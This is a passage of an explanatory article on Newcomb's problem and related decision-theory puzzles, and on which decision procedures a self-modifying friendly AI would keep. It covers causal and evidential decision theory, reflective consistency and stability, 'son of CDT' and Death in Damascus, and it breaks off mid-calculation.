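# Newcomb-like problems and stable decision procedures for a friendly AI

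## Newcomb's problem and what makes a decision procedure stable

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which the payoff depends on something that tends to match the agent's choice but isn't caused by it, such as a prediction of the choice, what a copy of the agent chooses, or an earlier cause of both the choice and the payoff. A decision procedure is the rule by which an agent turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about which procedure gets these problems right. In the 2000s, people who hoped to build a powerful and benevolent AI took up the dispute because an AI that can rewrite its own code may, when it faces a Newcomb-like problem, use its current procedure to judge that a different one would be better. They wanted to know which procedures an AI would keep after making that comparison, and whether its goals would stay the same if it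 rewrote itself.

### The two boxes

The Californian physicist William Newcomb thought up the original case, Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation, and his 1969 paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" then introduced it to other philosophers.

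An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing can now change the contents, and the agent knows all of this.

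| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's own version. Later versions made the box with the $1,000 transparent, which makes no difference because the agent already knew what was in it. Nozick did close one loophole: if the predictor expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin, it puts nothing in the box whose contents depend on its prediction. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI, closes a few others by specifying that nobody plays more than once and that the transparent box burns up if the agent leaves it behind, so the agent can't come back for it.

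### The case for one box

People who take one box tend to leave rich, while people who take two tend to leave with $1,000. Expected utility is the usual way to make this precise. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that option. Dollars can stand in for utility here.

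Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the agent makes. A one-boxer gets the million when the predictor is right and nothing when it is wrong, which comes to an average of

1,000,000*p*.

A two-boxer gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million on those occasions when the predictor is wrong:

1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*).

The two are equal when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, that is, when *p* = 0.5005. Above that, one-boxers do better on average.

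| Accuracy *p* | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

So the predictor needs nothing like omniscience. A slight edge over a coin toss is enough, because the visible sum is so small beside the hidden one. (In general the break-even accuracy is one half plus the visible sum divided by twice the hidden sum. With $500,000 in the transparent box it would be 0.75.)

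The predictor must be accurate "whichever choice the agent makes" because high overall accuracy alone is no reason to give up the $1,000. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take one box, and that the predictor guesses "one box" every time. It is right 99% of the time, but the two-boxers also find the million, and each leaves with $1,000 more than a one-boxer. The prediction has to vary with the choice. If the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability *a* and about two-boxers with probability *b*, one-boxers do better on average only when *a* + *b* is greater than 1.001.

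### The case for two boxes

One option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is not. A 1974 Scientific American column on readers' letters about the problem raised a variant that makes the argument vivid, in which other people can see into the opaque box from the far side. A friend on the far side will hope that the agent takes both boxes, whether she sees a heap of money or an empty box.

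Dominance reasoning is not always safe, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Many of the people who wrote to the magazine made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. They said the dominance argument assumes that the probability of each state is the same whatever the agent does. In Newcomb's problem it is not, since the million is probably there if the agent takes one box and probably missing if the agent takes two.

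Two-boxers reply that the cases differ causally. Studying helps to bring about a pass, whereas taking one box does nothing to bring about a million dollars and is only good news about what the predictor did earlier. The Encyclopedia compares this to medical cases in which one underlying cause produces both an illness and an attractive behaviour, neither of which causes the other. Abstaining from the behaviour would be a welcome sign of health, but it would not make anybody healthier.

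Two-boxers reason that the agent cannot now change *q*, the probability that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is therefore worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. One-boxers also calculate expected utility, but they disagree with two-boxers about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what the act would indicate.

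Two-boxing can also be defended without the dominance argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal version of the dominance principle is false and give counterexamples. They still favor taking both boxes because they think a rational choice is one that guides the agent towards the option with the most actual value.

One-boxers reply that they end up with more money. Most causal decision theorists accept this, but they say that Newcomb's problem is a peculiar situation set up to reward irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million could still have had $1,000 more. Some philosophers think this reply fails when the predictor is certain to be right, because the choice is then between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that oversimplifies, because the agent with the million would still have done better by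 taking both boxes, and certainty about the prediction does not change what the act causes. The dispute is more or less entirely about whether it matters that the agent would have done better, when no agent in the story ever collects the extra thousand.

### How people divide

Nozick remarked that almost everybody he tried the problem on found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. Philosophers are still split. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the most recent from this online index of philosophical work, reports that of 1,071 philosophers, 39.03% were two-boxers, 31.19% were one-boxers, and 30.81% fell under "other". The figures add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

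Opinion barely changed between 2009 and 2020. In comparable departments, counting people who gave no answer, one-boxers went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxers from 31.4% to 31.2%. Decision theorists favour two boxes much more strongly. Of the 48 who answered in 2020, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. Amateurs seem to lean the other way. When Martin Gardner put the problem to readers of his *Scientific American* column in the 1970s, they favoured one box by about 5 to 2, according to Slate. The specialists' preference may not mean that study reveals the right answer, because people who already find the causal argument compelling may be likelier to become decision theorists, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

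### Why AI designers took an interest

Both camps can accept a compromise, at least in part. Someone who expects to meet the predictor should first become the sort of person who takes one box. If she manages this before the predictor examines her, the change in her character causes the million to be there, so even a strict causal reasoner can see the point of it. At an accuracy of 0.99, this preparation raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. A causal decision theorist can therefore say that it is rational to cultivate the disposition but irrational to take only one box when the time comes. On this view, the mistake made by someone who arrives unprepared and takes both boxes was failing to prepare.

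This advice is hard for people to follow because they have no dependable way to give themselves a disposition. Someone who resolves to leave $1,000 on the table may still take it when they see it. But a program that can read and edit its own source code can replace the part that would take both boxes.

That possibility interested people who were thinking about "friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design study from the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used the term for AI systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He meant outward behaviour, not human friendship instincts copied into a machine. The term also covered AIs of any ability, including ones that had improved themselves far beyond the human level. He therefore ruled out safeguards that work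 only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since they might work well for a while and then fail completely. A designer who accepts this condition has to consider self-modification from the start, because a guarantee about the first version is worth little if it stops holding for later ones.

Yudkowsky did not want the first version's values frozen exactly as the programmers wrote them. If a later researcher worked out a better account of friendliness, a truly perfect friendly AI would redesign itself to fit that account. Where the programmers' definition fell short of what they intended, the AI would follow their intention. This makes what should survive harder to specify than the original text of the code.

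*Reflective Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a community site on rationality and AI, suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI would deal with Newcomb's problem by editing its own code to commit itself in advance to one choice. Understanding how such an AI will behave therefore requires a "reflectively consistent" decision theory, especially to ensure that a friendly value system lasts through the AI's changes to itself.

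That inference has a gap, because a program could switch from two-boxing to one-boxing and still value exactly what it valued before, much as an investor can change her strategy without changing what she wants the money for. An agent also has a reason to keep its goals, since changing them usually looks bad by the standards of the goals it already has. A smaller but better-supported worry is that designers who have studied one decision procedure closely may know very little about its replacement, including how the replacement will pursue those same goals or what changes it will make next.

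### Dynamic consistency, reflective consistency, reflective stability

Three terms for kinds of stability recur in this literature. In all three, "wishes" and "approves" are shorthand for how a program's calculation ranks the options.

An agent is **dynamically consistent** if it makes the choice it planned to make, provided nothing unexpected has happened in the meantime. Consider someone who values a sum of *A* dollars due in *t* days at *A*/(1 + 0.2*t*). She can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31. Today those are worth $14.29 and $15.28 to her, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 the same formula values them at $100 and $91.67, so she takes the $100. Two-boxers who hear about the game before the predictor examines them show a similar reversal, because they plan to take one box but take both after the examination.

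A decision procedure is **reflectively consistent** if an agent using it does not wish, by the procedure's own standards, to have a different one. A program that takes both boxes on causal grounds fails this test when it learns on Monday that the predictor will read its code on Tuesday, because its own calculation on Monday favours switching to a one-boxing procedure.

An agent can pass the first of these tests and fail the second. Suppose an eccentric pays $1,000,000 to any program whose code contains no expected-utility calculation. An expected-utility maximizer might carry out every plan it makes and still calculate that it would be better off with different code. Someone could offer a similar reward for not using any other procedure, so a claim of reflective consistency is meaningful only relative to some range of problems.

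**Reflective stability** is a property of one aspect of an agent at a time. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given a choice of how to construct a successor or change its own code, it will construct only successors that think similarly in that regard. Its example of an agent without this property is a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility clears a fixed bar. If the bar is 100, the satisficer will approve a copy of itself that it expects to achieve 120, but it will also approve a maximizer, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan, that it expects to achieve 300. Satisficing is therefore not reflectively stable, because the agent accepts successors that are not satisficers. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world will try to build only successors that care about the same thing,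 so its goal is reflectively stable, though this does not make it a good goal.

The meaning of "reflectively consistent" has shifted slightly over the years. In 2010, Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, which takes one box, and framed reflective consistency in terms of whether an agent wishes it had a different procedure. In the later Arbital usage, a satisficer is reflectively consistent because it will approve of building another satisficer, and stability is the stricter requirement that it approve of building nothing else. An agent that would accept a copy of itself as a second-best successor, but ranks some other design higher, is clearly inconsistent by the 2010 wording but may be consistent by the later one, depending on whether the better design is available.

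## Why prediction problems are used to test AI decision procedures

A program is often easier for a stranger to predict than a person usually is, because anyone with a copy of its code can read it or run it on the input it is about to receive. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that engineers design digital computers so that anyone can copy their state exactly. If the program's surroundings are also artificial, with no video feed from the outside world, a duplicate on a faster computer will reach the same choice first, giving anyone who watches it a perfect prediction of the original.

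Copies of a program create Newcomb-like problems even when nobody tries to predict anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a 2014 paper by Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two identical deterministic programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Neither program's choice causes the other's, but they run the same code on the same input, so they make the same choice and get either 2 points each or 1 point each.

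Cooperation can also do better when the players are less closely connected. The other player might be the program's own programmers, who know it well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose they cooperate when they expect it to cooperate and defect otherwise. Programs that cooperate then average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, and programs that defect average (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2. Cooperators average more at any accuracy above 75%. A causal decision theorist will object to these averages, as in Newcomb's problem, because the program gets one more point by defecting whatever the programmers have predicted.

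### The case for specifying an ideal procedure

Soares and Fallenstein think designers need a theory of such cases because testing can't cover everything. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which searches by variation and selection, to design an electronic circuit that would oscillate. The algorithm would have evolved an oscillator in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A very capable AI could also meet situations that none of its testers imagined, so its designers need to understand why its way of deciding should work in those situations.

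Some researchers want a precise definition of the best available decision. The definition would take the form of a procedure that, given a description of an environment and an agent inside it, identifies the agent's best action. Nobody could run this procedure, but it would define what practical methods are meant to approximate.

The obvious decision procedure is to calculate the expected utility of taking each available action and pick the action with the highest. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take only one of its actions. To evaluate the others, a designer has to specify what else would be different if the program took them. In everyday problems, most sensible ways of specifying this rank the actions identically. They don't in Newcomb's problem, because the ranking depends on whether the designer treats the prediction as varying with the choice.

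Yudkowsky also used Newcomb-like problems to test would-be AI researchers, which he gave as one reason for withholding the main idea of his then-unpublished solution. He would show them the problems, explain why the classical solution fails for an AI that can modify itself, and then ask them to solve a problem he knew was solvable.

A capable AI has reason to improve its own decision-making, and Soares and Fallenstein agree that it would fix some faults. But it would judge each change by the procedure it already had, and they argue that an AI that started with causal or evidential reasoning would leave other faults in place. Designers could instead tell the AI to work out which procedure people would have wanted after more thought, but they would then be relying on its existing procedure to answer that question. Soares and Fallenstein accept that this approach would not require a complete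 formal theory, though it may well require a better theory than anyone had. Their argument therefore makes a good case for studying decision procedures, but a weaker case that a complete formal theory is necessary.

### Which problems are a fair test

A hostile enough problem can make any decision procedure look bad, as the example of the eccentric who rewards code without expected-utility calculations showed. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a problem fair if doing worse than other agents on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. He requires that the agent do worse systematically, since the fact that someone wins the lottery doesn't make buying tickets sensible, and that the agent foresee doing worse. These conditions are too weak. If one gene causes both an illness and an attractive behaviour, people with the gene may do worse than people without it, and may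 know that they will, without having made a bad decision.

His solution is to look at a problem's mechanism, the steps that determine what each agent receives, and ask which facts about the agent those steps use.

In an **action-determined** problem, the payoff depends on the agent only through what the agent has already done. For example, if a brown button pays $1,000 and an orange button pays $10,000, the machine only has to register which button the agent pressed. No agent can systematically beat a well-informed causal decision theorist on such problems, because the agent's actions are its only influence on the payoff.

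In a **decision-determined** problem, the steps may also use a choice that the agent has not made yet, as long as the agent does face that choice at some point. Newcomb's problem uses the choice twice. At 7 a.m., say, the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent is the sort that will take only that box, and at 8 a.m. the choice determines which boxes the agent takes. The agent's name, age and reasons make no difference. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but the reverse is not true.

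In an **algorithm-dependent** problem, the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its choice. In Yudkowsky's example, the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence offers an agent a choice between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. The superintelligence can monitor the agent's thoughts, and it will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by picking the box that comes first alphabetically. An agent that takes box A because it has calculated that this will save her has still chosen based on consequences, so she dies.

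A program with access to its own code could escape by adding an exception that tells it to alphabetize, without calculating, if it faces two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on a certain day in 2109. An expected-utility maximizer that cares enough about the child will make this change, so it is reflectively inconsistent on this problem. Yudkowsky would think worse of a procedure that refused to make the change. He doesn't hold the inconsistency against the maximizer because the superintelligence has simply decided to favour one way of thinking, and an agent can't earn the reward by choosing well.

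An agent can't tell from past results alone which kind of problem it is in. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. The outcome would seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine, even though B could cause a month's illness in people with one genotype and a day's illness in people with another, if by coincidence only the first group had tried it. Someone who knows this, and knows she has the second genotype, should take B.

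Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem is not quite decision-determined, because he adds in a footnote that the opaque box is empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. Two agents can both take only the opaque box and receive different sums because one reasoned and the other tossed a coin. Yudkowsky fixes this by assuming that the predictor is equally reliable however the agent decides, either because the agent has no coin or because the predictor can model the toss.

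Neal finds Nozick's rule against randomizing as odd as a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. But randomizing does cause trouble if the predictor can't foresee the outcome. Suppose half the players take one box with probability 0.8, the other half do so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. It is right 80% of the time by predicting each group's more common choice. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the million is already there. She learns nothing more about the box from the result of her randomizing, so the correlation that made the problem interesting no longer exists for her.

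### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

One-boxers defend their choice by pointing to their winnings. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the usual causal reply in 1978, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. They wrote that if a skilled predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". If they are right, Newcomb's problem is no better a test of rationality than the Alphabetical Box.

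Yudkowsky replies by describing a predictor that really would be prejudiced. It leaves the opaque box empty for all followers of some theory Q, whatever they are going to choose. Everyone should take both boxes in that situation, including the followers of Q, because the choice has no connection with the contents. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills the box for anyone who is going to take only that box, whether that person is a causal decision theorist or someone who chooses one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet.

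This shows that the predictor does not penalize a way of thinking. Gibbard and Harper can still answer that it penalizes a choice, and that this choice is the rational one. They supported this with a variant in which players see what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the other $1,000. Out of a million players, 10,000 find the larger sum, and only 100 of those take the $1,000 as well. The rest explain that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of person who took it. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the money at that point, and concluded that something was wrong with the argument from riches. Yudkowsky would leave the money. He objects that they are judging the choice by their own theory, when they should ask what happens to agents who are disposed to make it. Anyone who relies on the argument from riches probably has to agree with him, which some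 one-boxers will not want to do.

A causal decision theorist could also say that only action-determined problems are fair. Yudkowsky sees some appeal in this, since it holds agents responsible only for things they have done. Against it he describes an agent called Gloria, who works out which choice brings the best average payoff to the agents who make it, and then makes that choice. No agent can systematically beat Gloria on decision-determined problems. That is true by construction, and Yudkowsky admits that it does not prove her more rational than a causal decision theorist. What he does claim is that a causal decision theorist who expected to meet such problems, and who cared only about results, would want to be like her. The philosopher James Joyce has replied that one can envy a one-boxer's opportunities without endorsing her choice. But someone designing an AI picks its procedure before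 any predictor examines it, and for that purpose Yudkowsky's limited claim is arguably enough. (Later proofs about self-modifying programs make a version of fairness one of their formal assumptions.)

### Could there be such a predictor?

Neal quotes several philosophers who suspect that nobody could ever face Newcomb's problem, in which case its fairness would hardly matter. Arif Ahmed, himself a one-boxer, calls the situation science-fictional and thinks no real person will ever be in it. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits the full intended description. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez challenged people who take the problem seriously to describe a case in full, including how a rational player could come to hold the beliefs it requires.

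Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man whose car has broken down in the desert promises a passing driver a reward for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, and once he is home he will have nothing to gain by paying. If the driver can see that he won't pay, she leaves him there. In Yudkowsky's version the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100, so a purely selfish driver expects to profit if she thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. She would rescue him for the money, not to reward irrationality.

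The driver doesn't have to be infallible either, since a faint blush may reveal something. Yudkowsky thinks that if other people's treatment of an agent depends even one part in 10,000 on its disposition, the causal calculation of expected utility is inaccurate. Such a small dependence often won't change the best choice, though. With a predictor that is right 50.01% of the time, one-boxers average $500,100 and two-boxers average $500,900. The dependence is more likely to matter when an agent is choosing an amount, such as how much to invest, because a small change in the calculation can then slightly change the best amount.

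Ordinary reputation does not create a Newcomb-like problem. If the driver judges the hitchhiker by his record of keeping promises, paying her today causes other people to trust him later, and causal decision theory takes that into account. Yudkowsky also concedes that real hitchhikers may differ in how readily they blush, and that some may wrongly believe they will pay. The hitchhiker case, the most lifelike example, is therefore not strictly decision-determined, and Yudkowsky's defence of fairness applies to it only approximately.

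Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge by describing a predictor that sorts people into categories by facts such as where they were born, whether they have studied philosophy and how large their brains are. It uses data on how often people in each category take one box. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and no one else, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If it also predicts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger category, it correctly predicts 77% of each group, far above the break-even accuracy of 50.05%. Collecting the data would require some dishonesty, because the first players would have to believe in a track record that did not yet exist.

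A 1992 experiment gives some idea of how predictable people are. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. The program was fictitious, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule based on those answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people.

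Players must also not know too much. In Neal's two-category example, a player who knows that she is in the smaller category, and knows how the predictor treats it, can deduce that the million is in the box. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about whether it is there. She must lack some of this knowledge and have no private reason to think she is unusual. Neal identifies conditions under which a player should believe that the advertised accuracy applies to her. He claims only that it is easy to imagine an experiment that meets them, not that an actual one certainly would.

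Neal concludes that the player should take both boxes in this version. Her choice and the prediction match because they have common causes, such as upbringing or genes. If she knew exactly what those causes were, she would do better taking both boxes, whatever the causes, and Neal infers that she should also take both when she doesn't know. He supports this with an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most people choose. Either every player finds the million or none does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Yet each player's choice is still evidence of what the majority chooses, and therefore of what is in the box.

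Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. Before the player learns the causes, her choice is evidence of what the box contains, and afterwards it is not, so he thinks these are two different problems that can have different answers. Neal's model is a good answer to the objection that the problem is impossible or underdescribed. It does much less to settle which choice is right, because his argument depends on a step that evidential decision theorists already dispute.

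Neal reaches the opposite conclusion when the predictor is almost perfect. He argues that predicting human players this accurately would require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell it was a simulation. Suppose a player thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and wants the real player to get the money either way. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. One-boxing is therefore worth (½ × $1,000,000) − (½ × $1,000) = $499,500 more on average, so even causal decision theory recommends it.

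Nobody can simulate a human player like this, but programs are routinely copied. Neal sets AI players aside because he takes the standard problem to be about humans, and he is not sure that the right decision for an AI would be the same. His argument for taking one box would apply only to a program that could not tell whether it was the original or the duplicate, and that cared about the original's winnings in both cases. The argument also does not cover a predictor who works out a program's choice just by reading its code, because then there is no duplicate that the program might be.

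## Causal decision theory and why it would rewrite itself

Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each possible outcome of an act by the probability that it would result if the agent did the act. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, sets out the version that Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed:

*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*A* □→ *O*) × *V*(*O*)

*U*(*A*) is the expected utility of act *A*, the sum runs over every possible outcome *O*, and *V*(*O*) is the value of *O*. The expression *A* □→ *O* means that if the agent did *A*, *O* would result. Evidential decision theory replaces *P*(*A* □→ *O*) with *P*(*O* | *A*), the probability of *O* given the news that the agent does *A*.

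The two probabilities can differ greatly. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates this with a standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Nearly everyone accepts that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, because somebody certainly shot him. But only someone who believes there was a second gunman would accept that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have.

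Even "would" is ambiguous, as McNamara shows with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Fred stands at the edge of a tall roof with no net below and then steps back. It seems true that he would have died if he had jumped. But a friend who knows that Fred isn't suicidal might say that he would have jumped only if there had been a net, and so would have lived. The friend has altered the past to make the jump more plausible, which philosophers call backtracking. CDT doesn't allow it. "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" backtracks in the same way, so a causal reasoner leaves it out and holds the past fixed until just before the act. (In a deterministic world the same past can't lead to a different act. The usual account therefore imagines a tiny violation of the laws of nature just beforehand.)

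In Newcomb's problem, the formula makes taking both boxes worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever probability the agent gives to that box being full. The agent therefore takes both, even if it is sure that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

### The same formula a day earlier

The program from the earlier example learns on Monday that a predictor, here a perfect one, will scan its code on Tuesday. It can keep its rule or replace it with one that takes only one box. If it kept its rule, the predictor would find a two-boxer and leave that box empty, so the program would get $1,000. If it switched, it would get $1,000,000, because the predictor would find a one-boxer and fill the box. Rewriting itself causes a gain of $999,000, so the program should be willing to pay any smaller sum to do it.

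Yudkowsky thinks this shows that Newcomb's problem differs from the medical cases two-boxers compare it with. In his example, one gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects them slightly. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. A causal reasoner would never bind itself in advance to avoid gum, since that would only raise its risk, but it would bind itself to take one box. Two-boxers can answer that the cases differ in timing, because an agent may be able to act before a prediction is made, but nobody can act before having their genes.

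Soares and Fallenstein find the same reversal when a program is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. The program can edit itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both versions can edit themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, a rewrite that makes the program cooperate will also make the copy cooperate, so it raises the payoff from 1 to 2. By time 3, the copy is separate, and editing the original no longer changes it. If the copy will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so a program that did not rewrite itself at time 1 will not do so at time 3 either, and gets 1.

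The program's goals are the same at both times. The only difference is that it treats more facts as beyond its influence as time passes. At time 1 it can foresee that it will later treat the copy's choice as fixed, and by its present standards it should prevent this.

### Son of CDT

The program rewrites itself into something narrower than a one-boxer, which people in this field call "son of CDT". According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal agent that rewrites itself at time *t* will from then on do whatever a causal calculation made at time *t* would have picked as best.

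Suppose one predictor scans the program on Sunday, the program rewrites itself on Monday, and a second predictor scans it on Tuesday. On Wednesday the program plays Newcomb's problem twice, once with the boxes the first predictor filled and once with the boxes the second filled. Both predictors are perfect, and *q* is the probability the program assigns on Monday to the Sunday predictor having put in the million. On Monday the program compares four rules.

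| Rule installed on Monday | Sunday predictor's boxes | Tuesday predictor's boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box from each | 1,000,000*q* | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000,000 |
| Two from Sunday's, one from Tuesday's | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 1,001,000 |
| One from Sunday's, two from Tuesday's | 1,000,000*q* | 1,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 |
| Two from each | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 2,000 |

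The second rule earns the most whatever *q* is. A general policy of one-boxing earns $1,000 less, because it gives up the visible money in a game whose outcome Monday's edit can't improve.

The Sunday predictor could have read the old code and foreseen the rewrite, so the program will find Sunday's opaque box empty. It will receive $1,001,000 in total, while a program that was already a one-boxer on Sunday would receive $2,000,000. But Monday's edit does not cause Sunday's scan, so this loss can't count against the exception in Monday's calculation. A program that did count it would already have been a one-boxer. This is why CDT never rewrites itself into a general one-boxer, however much it knows about the alternatives. This limit is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that a causal agent would choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems".

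The dividing line depends on causation, so it doesn't follow the calendar exactly. Someone who copied the code on Sunday but waits until Thursday to predict from that copy still counts as an early predictor. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents the son builds will use the same dividing line, the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote new code. A successor that moved the line to Tuesday night would take both boxes from the Tuesday predictor, and the son calculates that this would lose a million dollars.

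Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call Retro Blackmail to show a problem that this self-rewriting does not fix. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original code and a virus that would cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program can edit itself after he gets the code but before he decides. If it would install a rule against paying, he could work that out from the original code and would not release the virus.

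The causal calculation, by contrast, leads the program to refuse the edit, because it treats his reading of the old code as independent of the edit. If he is going to release the virus, a program with the new rule loses $150 million and a program without it loses $100 million. If he isn't, the rule makes no difference. A program certain that he expected it to refuse would even pay $49 million to keep the new rule out, since it calculates that the rule would cost it $50 million.

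### Envying the one-boxer

Defenders of CDT knew about the advance calculation long before anyone applied it to programs, and they don't think it counts against their theory. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce imagines a two-boxer called Rachel, whose rich one-boxing friend Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich too. Rachel answers that the million was never there for her. Given what the predictor expected, $1,000 was the most she could get, and she got it. She can admit that she wishes she were like Irene, but only in the sense that she wishes she had Irene's options. If she had them, she would still think it right to take the extra thousand.

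This is consistent for a Rachel who never had a chance to prepare, and pointing again to Irene's winnings doesn't refute it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that comparing winnings doesn't show much in general, because for almost any two theories, a suitable case can make either one look worse. He describes a case with several choices in sequence where evidential decision theorists predictably do worse than causal ones.

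Rachel's answer is weaker if she could have prepared. A self-modifying program can choose on Monday which options it will have on Wednesday, and staying a two-boxer is a mistake by CDT's own standards. Joyce defends taking both boxes, but he gives the program no reason to keep the rule that leads it to do so.

Another defence is that binding oneself is a separate act from choosing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he says that this turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. On this view, Monday's answer and Wednesday's answer don't conflict, because they are answers to different questions. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reports that most decision theorists are similarly untroubled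 by CDT's recommendation to commit.

The separation seems right for a person who has arranged for a machine to take one box on her behalf, but it fits a program less well. Son of CDT uses a different rule, but it still weighs outcomes and has to handle games that nobody foresaw on Monday, so it isn't an automaton in Schwarz's sense. The causal theorist may therefore be right that two-boxing is the rational act, and a designer may still be right to expect that a program built on CDT will stop using CDT.

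### Death in Damascus

CDT can also be unstable within a single decision. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) retells an old story that Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that their appointment was always there. In the decision problem based on this story, Death works from a book written weeks earlier from reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in the city the book names.

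Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the predictions are right 90% of the time. Let *x* be the man's own probability that he will go to Aleppo. The probability that the book names Damascus is then 0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*), or 0.9 − 0.8*x*. Going to Aleppo saves him in just that case, so

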